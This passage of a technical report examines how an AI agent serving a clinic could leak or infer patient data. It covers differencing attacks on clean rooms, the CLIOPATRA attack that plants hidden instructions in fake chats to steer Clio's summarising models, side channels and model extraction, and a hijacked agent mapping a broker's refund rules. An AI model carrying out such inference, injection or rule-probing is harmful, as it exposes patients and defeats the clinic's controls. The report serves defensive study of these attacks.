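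Snowflake runs differential privacy through a background task that customers can suspend to save money. If someone later turns differential privacy on for a clean room while the task is suspended, it will appear to work but will not be secure. The clinic should therefore test the protection by repeating a query and checking that the privacy budget falls.

### Programs that find attacks

Experts used to need months to attack a query system. Creţu and colleagues automated the attack with QuerySnout, a program that searches for questions whose combined answers reveal one fact about one person. The attacker needs some knowledge of that person and a copy of the clean room's software to test questions on.

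QuerySnout begins with 100 random sets of 100 queries each. It runs them on practice datasets where the target's secret is 0 in some and 1 in others, and trains a simple statistical model to predict the secret from the answers. It keeps the sets that predict best, changes them slightly and repeats this for up to 200 rounds. The attacker then runs the best set on the real system.

Creţu and colleagues tried this on Diffix, a system that adds noise and suppresses small groups, and on a simplified version of TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses for census tables. Both systems give the same answer each time a question is repeated, so averaging repeated answers doesn't work. Random guessing would be right half the time.

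| System | Accuracy when the attacker has similar data | Accuracy when the attacker has every record except the secret value |
|---|---|---|
| Diffix | 78–80% | 88–92% |
| TableBuilder | 85–86% | 97–99% |

With similar data, QuerySnout matched or beat the best attacks experts had designed for these systems. Nearly all its success came from differencing, which it rediscovered on its own. Even when limited to ten queries, it was right 69% of the time against Diffix on one dataset.

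The program also reached near-optimal accuracy against a system with Laplace noise when the total budget was 5 or 10. This is consistent with the theory, since those budgets permit a large leak. An agent that used a budget of 5 on a single count about one patient would guess her secret correctly about 96% of the time.

*QueryCheetah* (2024) is a faster successor. Neither program uses a language model, but QuerySnout's code is public, so an agent that can run programs in its sandbox could run it there. The clean room would receive only the final 100 queries, because the agent would practice on its own copy. The clinic can use the same programs to test its settings before giving the agent access.

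Approving every query in advance blocks this kind of search, but a fixed set of reports can leak too. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) describes an attack on US census data in which the attacker saw only one statistic for every four people and could not choose the statistics. A solver first checks whether the published numbers leave only one possible value for the target's secret. If several are possible, a statistical model trained on 20,000 simulated datasets picks the most likely one.

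When Mao and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 1,000 people, DeSIA correctly inferred the secret value for 14% of targets, while earlier methods got hardly any. A version that infers whether a person is in the data found 10%. Differential privacy with ε = 1 would limit the success rate to 0.27% at that false alarm rate. The attacker knew everything about the target except the secret value, which is more than most outsiders know about a patient. The clinic's agent might know that much if it also handles bookings.

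### Language models as attackers

There appears to be no published test of language-model agents against a commercial clean room. The closest study, *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines data agents, which turn a user's request into database queries and write up the results. It tested four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent, in May 2026. These are analytics services without a clean room's limits on combined answers.

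In one attack, a user asks a series of permitted questions and combines the answers to reconstruct protected data. This worked 0% of the time on Databricks and 12% on BigQuery. In another, the user gives the agent one broad goal, and the agent splits it into permitted queries and combines the results. This worked 4% of the time on Databricks and 12% on BigQuery. The open-source agents did worse, with the two attacks succeeding between 8% and 44% of the time.

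Each rate is based on 25 attempts, so 4% means one success. The attempts were fixed before the test began, so the test didn't measure what a persistent agent could do by adapting. It does show that an agent can carry out a differencing attack without the user spelling out the steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system has to track what it discloses over a whole session, because checks on single queries miss this kind of leak.

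Private facts can also leak when several agents each answer questions about a different table. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) presents 119 scenarios of this kind. In the main example, one agent can match customer numbers with names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker that questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is probably worried about his heart.

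The attacker was Qwen3-32B, an open model. The defending agents decided for themselves whether to answer, and Patil and colleagues compared several sets of instructions for them:

| Defending model | Instructions | Sensitive attempts blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reason step by step | 31% | 69% |
| | Consider what the questioner may be trying to learn | 89% | 57% |
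| | Share histories and vote | 87% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reason step by step | 34% | 66% |
| | Consider what the questioner may be trying to learn | 97% | 53% |
| | Share histories and vote | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | Reason step by step | 71% | 64% |
| | Consider what the questioner may be trying to learn | 94% | 62% |
| | Share histories and vote | 88% | 66% |

Sharing histories works for the same reason as a pooled budget. An agent that sees only its own conversation can't tell what the questioner already knows. But even the best defence let through a few per cent of the attacks, and an attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan in every scenario, so the results don't measure whether it could have found the combination on its own. More capable agents would need less of that help.

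### How fake chats defeated Clio's protections

Clio is Anthropic's system for learning how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It relies on protections similar to those of a clean room, but it is not one because nobody can send it queries. One model summarises each chat and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters and drops clusters that are too small. A second model describes each remaining cluster, and an auditing model rates the description for privacy from 1 to 5. Clio discards anything rated 2 or lower.

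Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own copy of this system. They mixed 1,000 real chats from a public collection with invented medical chats, such as one from a son asking about his 47-year-old father, who has a history of lung cancer. The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention the same age, gender and symptom, so that Clio will probably put them in the same cluster as the target's chat.
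2. These chats also contain hidden instructions telling the models to include the disease in the cluster's description.
3. If the target's chat joins the cluster, the cluster is large enough to survive. If it doesn't, Clio drops the 49 fake chats for being too few.
4. The attacker finds the description and reads the disease in it.

The minimum size thus works in the attacker's favour, because a surviving cluster is a sign that the target is in it.

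With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for an attacker who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone. The rate with other companies' models was between 42% and 81%, which may be partly because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. These rates include guesses made when no useful description appeared. When the attacker answered only after finding a useful description, it answered for 17% of the targets with Claude and was right every time. With Qwen models, it answered for 65% and was right about 98% of the time.

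The attack became weaker as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attacker extracted the disease for only 2% of targets, even when it knew five symptoms, but it was still always right about those. In a separate test, it recovered access keys from 56 of 100 coding chats. Those chats had told the model to reproduce the key exactly, which made them easier targets than most.

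The auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating, and its explanation was that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. A stronger auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also flagged none. The audit, like a minimum group size, applied to each description separately and did not account for what the reader already knew.

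Annamalai and colleagues ran the same attack on Urania, a system from Google that does a similar job with differential privacy. The table shows how often the attacker was right when it named a disease:

| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

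Urania's noise sometimes puts an unrelated disease in a description, so the attacker can no longer trust the descriptions. Urania worked much better than the auditor even with an ε of 25, which provides almost no formal privacy guarantee. However, its summaries are less useful and cover fewer topics.

The experiments involved no real patients and did not test Anthropic's own system. In *Research highlight*, Desfontaines points out that Anthropic probably doesn't publish Clio's full output and analyses only a sample of chats, so the practical risk may be low. He criticizes Anthropic for presenting the design as private even without those precautions.

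The clinic's agent would have a similar opportunity if it could both register patients and query the clean room. If the minimum group size were 100, it could create 99 fictitious patients at a real patient's postcode and ask for the group's total medication costs. It would know the fictitious patients' costs, so it could subtract them from the total to learn the real patient's. Differential privacy prevents this because its noise hides one person's contribution even if every other record is fake. A clinic that relies on minimum group sizes should not let an agent write to the tables it queries.

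## Computing on data that stays encrypted

A clean room's software has to read the clinic's records to answer questions about them. Encrypted computation removes that need, and four methods are relevant to agents:

| Method | Who holds the keys | Who computes | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The data's owner holds the secret key | A server with a key that cannot decrypt | Whoever has the secret key |
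| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody; each server holds one share of the data | The servers together | Whoever receives all the result's shares |
| Private information retrieval | The person asking | The database's server | The person asking |
| Threshold signing | Each signer holds one share of the signing key | The signers together | Whoever receives the signature |

### Homomorphic encryption

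Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, define the fully homomorphic kind, which allows any calculation, using three keys. The public key encrypts, the secret key decrypts, and the evaluation key lets its holder compute on encrypted data without reading it. If *c* is the encrypted form of the data *m*, then for any function *f*

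Decrypt(*secret key*, Evaluate(*evaluation key*, *c*, *f*)) = *f*(*m*).

The clinic could encrypt its patients' unpaid bills and send them to a cloud company with the evaluation key. The company would add them up and return an encrypted total that only the clinic could decrypt.

Multiplication is the slow part. In CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that many encrypted language models use, an encrypted value can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. In Kanpak and Unat (2026), *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, the limit is 13 multiplications, and each refresh takes 0.37 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre processor.

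The server also can't take shortcuts that depend on the data. An ordinary program stops searching a list when it finds a match, but a server that cannot see the match has to process the whole list.

### Adding numbers that no server knows

Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several servers, often by secret sharing. Suppose two clinics, one with 42 missed appointments and the other with 30, want to know their combined total. Each clinic splits its number into three shares and sends one to each of three servers. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

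| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 17 | 63 | 63 | 42 |
| Shares of 30 | 88 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Each server's total | 4 | 83 | 86 | 72 |

Server A adds its shares, 17 and 88, to get 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101. The other two servers do the same with their shares, and the three totals sum to 72, the right answer.

A clinic picks two of its shares at random and calculates the third. If servers A and B compare their shares of 42, which are 17 and 63, the secret could still be any number from 0 to 100, because each possible secret matches exactly one value of the third share. All three servers together can recover the secret, so the protection fails if one company, or one agent with administrator rights, controls all of them.

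Multiplying two shared numbers *x* and *y* takes more work, because each server's share of *x* has to be combined with every other server's share of *y*. One solution is to give the servers shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *ab* in advance. The servers then reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which say nothing about *x* and *y* because *a* and *b* are random. They can now calculate shares of

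*xy* = *ab* + *d* × *b* + *e* × *a* + *d* × *e*

without multiplying any two secrets. Each set of random numbers works only once, so long calculations need a large supply of them.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar models privately. Of these, 55 assume that participants may try to learn the private data but will follow the rules. Only four defend against participants who break the rules, as a hijacked agent in charge of a server may well do.

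### Private lookups

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch a record without the database's owner learning which one. In an example from *IM-PIR* (2025), a database contains the numbers 2, 6, 7 and 5, and the client wants the third. The client encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the server. The server multiplies each record by the matching encrypted digit and adds the results:

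2 × 0 + 6 × 0 + 7 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 7.

The server gets an encrypted 7, which only the client can decrypt. The server has to process every record for every query, because skipping one would reveal that the client did not want that record.

If two servers have copies of the database, the client can instead split the list into random shares and send one to each. This is more efficient, but *ZipPIR* (2026) notes that it is hard to ensure in practice that the servers do not collude.

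This method would be a poor way to give an agent access to patient records. The agent could fetch them all, one by one, and the clinic's log would not show which patients it had looked up. The method suits cases where the secret is in the query. One use that *ZipPIR* lists is checking whether a password appears in a database of stolen ones. The clinic's broker could check its own passwords this way without revealing them to the database's owner.

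### Signing without the key

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key approved a message. In threshold signing, several computers each hold a share of the key and produce signatures together without assembling the full key. Many schemes need only some of the computers to sign, such as two out of three.

The arithmetic is simplest for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the Ed25519 keys common in SSH. The main part of such a signature is

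*s* = *k* + *e* × *d* mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key, *k* is a secret random number used only once, and *n* is a public constant. Anyone can calculate *e* from the message and other public values. As a toy example, let the key be 42 and the random number 30, with the same shares as before, and let *e* be 5. The three signers calculate

- 88 + 5 × 17, which is 72 modulo 101
- 20 + 5 × 63, which is 32
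- 23 + 5 × 63, which is 35.

These sum to 38, the same result as 30 + 5 × 42. Real schemes use numbers with more than 70 digits and add steps to stop signers from cheating.

An agent can get a valid signature from these computers without coming any closer to knowing the key. But if the clinic paid a supplier in cryptocurrency, a hijacked agent could request a signature on a transfer to an attacker, and the cryptocurrency network would accept the transfer. The signers therefore need rules about amounts and recipients, as a broker does. They also need to see the full payment, because they cannot check it from the number *e* alone. The agent could hold one share itself, as long as no signature is possible without a signer that enforces the rules.

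Threshold signing can't protect the clinic's Stripe key, because Stripe expects the key itself in every request.

### What the result gives away

These methods hide the inputs from the computers that process them, but they do not protect what the permitted output reveals. The clinic that contributed 42 missed appointments learns that the total is 72, so it can work out that the other clinic had 30. Karthikeyan and colleagues call this the standard guarantee in secure computation and suggest adding noise to results where such inference is a concern.

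How much an agent learns therefore depends on its role. Suppose the agent does the computing but never sees the result. The clinic gives it encrypted bills and an evaluation key, and the agent's tools produce an encrypted total. Neither a prompt injection nor a self-directed model can extract the amounts from that data without breaking the encryption or finding the secret key elsewhere. But the agent can't act on the amounts or the total, so it can't send reminders only to patients who owe more than $500. It could also return a false total, since anyone with the public key can encrypt a made-up number.

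An agent given the decrypted result can act on it, but the encryption no longer protects that result from the agent. The clinic therefore has to decide which calculations to allow and how often. A calculation that simply returns one patient's record would expose that record to the agent, so whoever holds the secret key must check what they are decrypting.

Letting one agent both compute on the clinic's encrypted data and read the decrypted answers is especially risky with CKKS. Kanpak and Unat mention a known attack that uses decrypted results to recover the secret key. It does not apply to their system, because the client never returns a decrypted result to the server. An agent with both roles could attempt the attack, unless the clinic added enough noise to each answer before releasing it.

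### AgentCrypt

Karthikeyan and colleagues at J.P. Morgan designed AgentCrypt for agents that pass private data to one another. The first of its three levels offers no protection.

At Level 2, every cell in a database has a policy stating who may read it. When a database agent looks up a cell, its tool encrypts the contents with identity-based encryption before the agent receives them. A role such as "Aaron's manager" serves as the public key, and a key server gives the matching private key to whoever has that role. In one example, Alice should receive the salary of Aron, whom she manages, but an agent confuses him with Aaron. She receives Aaron's encrypted salary but can't decrypt it because she isn't his manager.

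At Level 3, the database agent can also compute on the data. It normally reads the data unencrypted, and a wrapper, an ordinary program around the model, encrypts whatever the agent sends out so that only someone entitled to see every record the agent used can decrypt it. This prevents indirect leaks. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's, and she asks for her own if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. Which salary she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than that. Under AgentCrypt's rule, she can't decrypt the answer because it depends on Charlie's record.

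That rule would also keep most people from seeing an average over all patients, so AgentCrypt allows approved tools that compute particular statistics, each with its own looser policy. These tools need the same protection against differencing that a clean room needs.

Karthikeyan and colleagues give a formal security definition in which the attacker controls everything the model writes but cannot alter the wrapper. Their guarantee requires every private item to have a correct policy and all the agent's output to go through the wrapper. A missing policy produces an error instead of the data, but if the database agent had a web browser outside the wrapper, it could send the records anywhere.

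AgentCrypt does more to control who receives data than to keep data from agents. At Level 3, the database agent normally has the raw records in its context. In one configuration that Karthikeyan and colleagues tested, users also give their secret keys to the agent that answers them, so the agent can read everything its user may read.

Optional homomorphic encryption keeps chosen data unreadable to the database agent. The identifiers and column headings stay unencrypted, so the clinic's agent could still see who is a patient if the identifiers were names. The agent also holds keys that convert encrypted results into a form a particular user can decrypt. These keys would work on a single patient's record as well as on a total, so the wrapper's rules are still necessary. Sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds on a small cloud server.

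In 914 test scenarios, no one without permission could decrypt private data, and the agents completed their tasks correctly about 84% of the time. The total appears to count one set of 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of accidental error. In the other 338 scenarios, which involved attacks and harder mix-ups, the agents were correct only about 63% of the time. They failed all 12 tasks based on real data thefts, though the data stayed protected.

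The perfect privacy score mostly confirms that the software works as designed, because the wrapper encrypts the output whatever the model does. It does not measure what an authorised agent might do with data after decrypting it.

### The cost of an encrypted language model

In the setups described so far, the agent's model has run normally and only its tools have handled encrypted data. The clinic could instead have the model run on encrypted data, so the company operating it could not read the prompts or answers. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The table compares the time to generate one token with the time *VIPIR* (2026) measured for a private lookup. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) estimated its figure by timing the model's parts separately. The last three rows are published results that Das and colleagues collected.

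| Task and method | Model size (parameters) | Time | Data exchanged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a 64 GiB database | None | About 0.03 seconds of server time | One encrypted query and reply | *VIPIR* |
| Homomorphic encryption, client offline | 0.12 billion | 544 seconds per token, after 77 minutes for the prompt | Encrypted prompt and final answer | Kanpak and Unat |
| Homomorphic encryption, client online | 8 billion | 97 seconds per token | An encrypted exchange for each token | Yu and colleagues |
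| Three servers with secret shares | 7 billion | 164 seconds per token | 2.1 GB per token | Das and colleagues |
| Two parties, combining both methods | 7–13 billion | 832 seconds per token | 5.6 GB per token | Das and colleagues |
| Two parties and a trusted supplier of random keys | 7–13 billion | 23–38 seconds per token, excluding preparation | 12–19 GB per token, plus 255–419 GB of keys | Das and colleagues |

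At 97 seconds per token, a short letter of 200 tokens would take more than five hours. With three servers, the same letter would take about nine hours and generate about 420 GB of traffic. An agent often reads and writes many thousands of tokens in one task.

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. Das and colleagues compared 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose results were directly comparable. Speed also depends on how many requests a system handles together. One homomorphic system averages 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 requests at once, but takes about 28 minutes per token for a single request.

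Refreshing encrypted values takes up much of the time. Kanpak and Unat's system needs 1,072 refreshes for each token of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and these take roughly 395 of the 544 seconds. The server also has to choose the next word without learning which one it chose, so it processes the whole vocabulary every time. Yu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes of memory once prepared for encrypted computation.

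Processing an encrypted prompt has become much faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported processing 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for the same number of tokens. But 128 tokens is about 100 words, and none of these times include generating an answer.

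The models are also small. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional model to run fully under these protections has 13 billion parameters. That maximum hasn't grown since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion parameters. They estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption.

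### Practical uses and long-term secrecy

Private lookups, threshold signatures, and simple totals across organisations are practical now. The clinic could use secret sharing to compare its missed appointments with those of other clinics, and let its agent read only the combined figure. Running a capable agent's model under encryption is not practical, and an enclave can hide prompts from the hosting company with far less computation. Even a fast encrypted model would produce encrypted requests, which someone would have to decrypt before ordinary tools could use them.

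Encrypted records may also need to stay secret for decades. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, every proposed standard for fully homomorphic encryption relies on lattice problems being hard to solve, and designers often use lattices with extra structure for speed. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack as far from practical against current US standards but likely to improve. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers.

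Those standards use much smaller lattices than Kanpak and Unat's system, so the assessment does not settle how soon homomorphic encryption might be at risk. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for other ways to build systems that compute on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

Someone could copy the clinic's encrypted records today and decrypt them if a better attack is found later, when many of the diagnoses would still be sensitive. Simple secret shares like those of 42 and 30 avoid this risk, because no computer can recover the number while one share is missing. For records that must stay private for a lifetime, the clinic has reason to prefer secret sharing if it can find servers that will not collude.

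## Measuring what leaks through answers, errors and timing

An agent can learn about a system it cannot see into by sending requests and comparing the replies. The clinic's broker hides the payment key and its own rules, but it allows some refunds and refuses others, and each outcome rules out some possibilities for what is hidden. The agent may also notice how long a reply takes or how large it is. Someone watching the network can observe the same timing and size without sending any requests.

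### Counting the possible replies

The theory of quantitative information flow measures such leaks in bits. A secret with *N* equally likely values contains log₂ *N* bits. Suppose a service is deterministic, so the same secret and request always produce the same reply, and the agent can distinguish *k* different replies. The replies sort the possible secrets into at most *k* groups, and the agent learns only which group contains the secret. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* shows that the agent's chance of guessing the secret in one try rises from 1/*N* to at most *k*/*N*. One request therefore reveals at most log₂ *k* bits.

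Replies count as different if the agent can tell them apart in any way. A broker that replies only "approved" or "refused" can reveal up to 1 bit per request. If refusals take either 10 or 50 milliseconds, the agent can distinguish three replies, and the limit rises to about 1.6 bits.

*Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, by Phan, Bang and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to an agent that chooses each request based on earlier replies. After *n* requests, the leak is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible reply sequences. If each request has *k* possible replies, there are at most *kⁿ* sequences, so the limit is *n* × log₂ *k* bits.

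### Guessing a PIN and a key

The amount that leaks in practice depends heavily on what the replies reveal:

| Secret | What each reply reveals | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | Whether the PIN is higher or lower | At most 14 |
| Four-digit PIN | Whether the guess is right | About 5,000 on average |
| Random 32-character key, 64 possible symbols | Whether the guess is right | About 3 × 10⁵⁷ on average |
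| The same key | Whether each successive character is right | At most 2,048 |

A four-digit PIN contains log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits. A higher-or-lower answer to a guess can halve the remaining possibilities, so 14 answers are enough to find the PIN. A right-or-wrong answer also reveals at most 1 bit, but a wrong guess eliminates only one PIN. Smith explains the difference by counting the possible sequences of answers: *n* higher-or-lower answers can separate secrets into 2ⁿ groups, while *n* right-or-wrong answers can separate them into only *n* + 1.

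The key has 64³², or 2¹⁹², possible values, far too many to try. But if the service reveals how many leading characters are right, the agent can find the first character in at most 64 tries, then the second, and so on, for at most 32 × 64 = 2,048 tries in total. Each try has 33 possible replies, so it can reveal at most about 5 bits. That limit would allow an attack in 39 tries, but the actual attack takes about 1,000 on average because most tries reveal much less.

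Limiting attempts works well when the agent learns only whether each guess is right or wrong. With ten attempts, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. If it also learned whether each guess was too high or too low, ten answers would leave only about ten possible PINs. A limit also lets anyone lock out the PIN's owner by entering ten wrong PINs.

### Rare replies that reveal everything

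The 1-bit limit applies to the average gain in the agent's chances, but a single reply can reveal more. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) therefore measures the leak from each reply separately from the average. For the PIN, the reply "wrong" reveals about 0.00014 bits, while "right" reveals all 13.3.

In Smith's example, a program prints the whole secret if the secret is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. By the usual measure, which averages the remaining uncertainty, about seven-eighths of the information stays hidden, yet the agent learns the entire secret one time in eight. Similarly, an error message that includes the clinic's payment key once in a million requests leaks little on average, but an agent that sees that message has the key.

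In *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, Heusser and Malacaria (2010) search for such cases in program code. They check only whether a function can produce more than *N* different outputs, which is much easier than measuring the exact leak. Their method runs the function *N* + 1 times with different secrets and the same public input, and a program called a model checker looks for values that make all the outputs differ. They tested it on four known leaks in the Linux kernel and proved that the official patches closed three of them. In one leak, a very large number from the user made a subtraction wrap around, and the function returned data it should have withheld.

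Each check of the Linux code took between about 90 seconds and 100 minutes, for functions of 63 to 237 lines. Such checks are practical for the small part of a broker that handles keys, but not for the whole system around an agent.

### Learning rules from refusals

An agent can also work out the broker's rules. Suppose the broker allows one refund after each booking lookup. The agent tries several sequences, each in a new session:

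| Requests | Reply to the last request |
|---|---|
| Refund | Refused |
| Look up, refund | Allowed |
| Look up, refund, refund | Refused |
| Look up, refund, look up, refund | Allowed |

The results suggest that a completed refund returns the broker to its starting state. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that makes such inferences systematically. It learns finite automata, which are systems that have a fixed number of internal states and move between them in response to requests.

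L* keeps a table with a row for each sequence it has tried and a column for each follow-up test. It treats two sequences with identical rows as leading to the same state until a new test separates them. Once the table is consistent, it proposes a complete set of rules. A "teacher" either confirms the rules or gives a sequence for which they are wrong, and L* uses that sequence to improve the table.

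For a system with *n* states and *r* kinds of request, L* makes at most *n* proposals. The number of sequences it tests grows no faster than *r* × *m* × *n*², where *m* is the length of the longest correction. A real broker doesn't correct wrong proposals, so the agent has to check them by trying more sequences, and it can miss rules that those sequences never trigger. For example, if only one random password triggers a rule, the agent has to guess that password to discover the rule.

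Numerical limits are easier to find. The agent could search amounts up to $2,400 and find the clinic's $200 cap to the nearest cent in 18 tests, halving the remaining range each time. But every test below the cap would issue a real refund, which the clinic might notice. Limiting refusals across all sessions slows this kind of search, but also stops honest agents that make repeated mistakes.

Detailed error messages help an agent map permissions. An agent that reads "This key cannot issue refunds" learns to look for another key. A broker with eight refusal messages and one approval message can reveal up to log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits per request, compared with 1 bit if all refusals look the same. A single request can fully reveal a yes-or-no secret. If the broker replies "access denied" for a patient's file and "not found" for a stranger's, the agent can find out whether someone is a patient.

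The remedy is to return a uniform error, with the same text, status code, size and delay in every case, and record the real reason in a log that only staff can read. An honest agent then can't correct a mistyped payment number by itself, and staff spend more time finding faults. The clinic can limit these drawbacks by using uniform errors only for replies that depend on patient data. It can still explain its refund limits, since ScopeGate blocked its attacker even while explaining each refusal.

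### Copying a model from its scores

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or learning about its structure, by querying it. Suppose a model rates each refund's risk of fraud from 20 numbers, such as the amount and the days since the appointment. If it uses logistic regression, a common method, its score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *b*)),

where the *x* values are the inputs, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are secret. An agent that chooses the inputs and sees the score can rearrange this as

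ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *b*.

Each request gives one linear equation with 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable requests reveal the whole model if the scores are precise. The agent can then work out privately which false refunds would pass. If the model returns only "pass" or "review", the agent needs many more requests to find the boundary. However, hiding the score also prevents honest software from using it to send the riskiest cases to a person first.

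Queries can also reveal something about the structure of models too large to copy this way. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found evidence that an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison, has a decoder-only design, meaning that it processes each word using just the words before it. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The model responded faster when a text began the same way as an earlier one, even if the endings differed, which is possible only with a decoder-only design.

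### Response time

Side channels often arise because a program stops work early. Java's standard function for comparing two arrays stops at the first difference, so a slower reply means more leading characters are right. This allows the 2,048-try attack even if the service returns only "wrong". According to Phan and colleagues, Google's Keyczar security library used this function, which could have let attackers forge signatures. The observer is whoever sends the guesses, which could be the agent itself.

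Phan and colleagues built a tool that finds such attacks automatically. They tested it on a database of law enforcement staff that withholds the identity numbers of undercover employees. The server takes longer to search a range that contains a hidden number, because it then writes an error to its log. By narrowing the range, the tool could find one hidden number among 98 possibilities in seven searches. The tool's calculations assume that attackers can measure times exactly, so an attacker on a busy network would have to repeat each search and average the times.

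A key comparison that always checks every character prevents the timing leak and adds almost no time. For a database, the server can hold every reply until a fixed deadline, but if ordinary searches take 50 milliseconds and the slowest takes two seconds, every search has to take two seconds. Random delays slow searches less, but the agent can average them out, as it can with the clean room's noise.

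### Message size and network traffic

AI services usually stream an answer one or a few tokens at a time, so packet sizes vary with the lengths of the words, even under TLS encryption. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or another user of the same Wi-Fi, can see those sizes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

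In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such an observer could recognise one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98%, compared with about 50% for guessing, on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

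McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,001 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could catch at least 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms. The experiment was too small to establish this, because each model received fewer than 12,000 ordinary questions in total. If the observer catches 5% of target conversations, even one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary questions would make about 95% of the alarms wrong.

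They tested three countermeasures on versions of GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models:

| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random-length text to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data with every token |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

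OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after learning of the attack. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk for now. Their other results support this. Against one model where the attack scored 93.4% without padding, an attacker who wanted to catch 10% of rare target conversations would find that about 98% of alarms were false. The clinic could also wait for the complete answer instead of streaming it, although the answer's total length would still be visible.

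Agents may be easier to recognise than chatbots, because their tool calls create distinctive bursts of traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attack called AgentPrint. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect, at identifying which agent produced a traffic recording.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including medical reasoning and contract analysis. A classifier given only encrypted traffic identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and tasks remained detectable from one agent's traffic alone. In conversations with a single model, it identified with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of question the user had asked. The tests assumed an observer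 who knew all the possible categories in advance, and the researchers recorded the agents' traffic on the machine that ran them, without the noise of a real network.

Compression creates a different leak through size. Compression programs shorten repeated text, so a web request containing a secret session token becomes smaller when text the attacker put in the same request matches part of the token. Phan and colleagues' tool found this attack, known as CRIME, which also requires the attacker to see the compressed size. The clinic can avoid the problem by not compressing secrets together with text from an agent, though this makes messages larger.

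### Shared prompt caches

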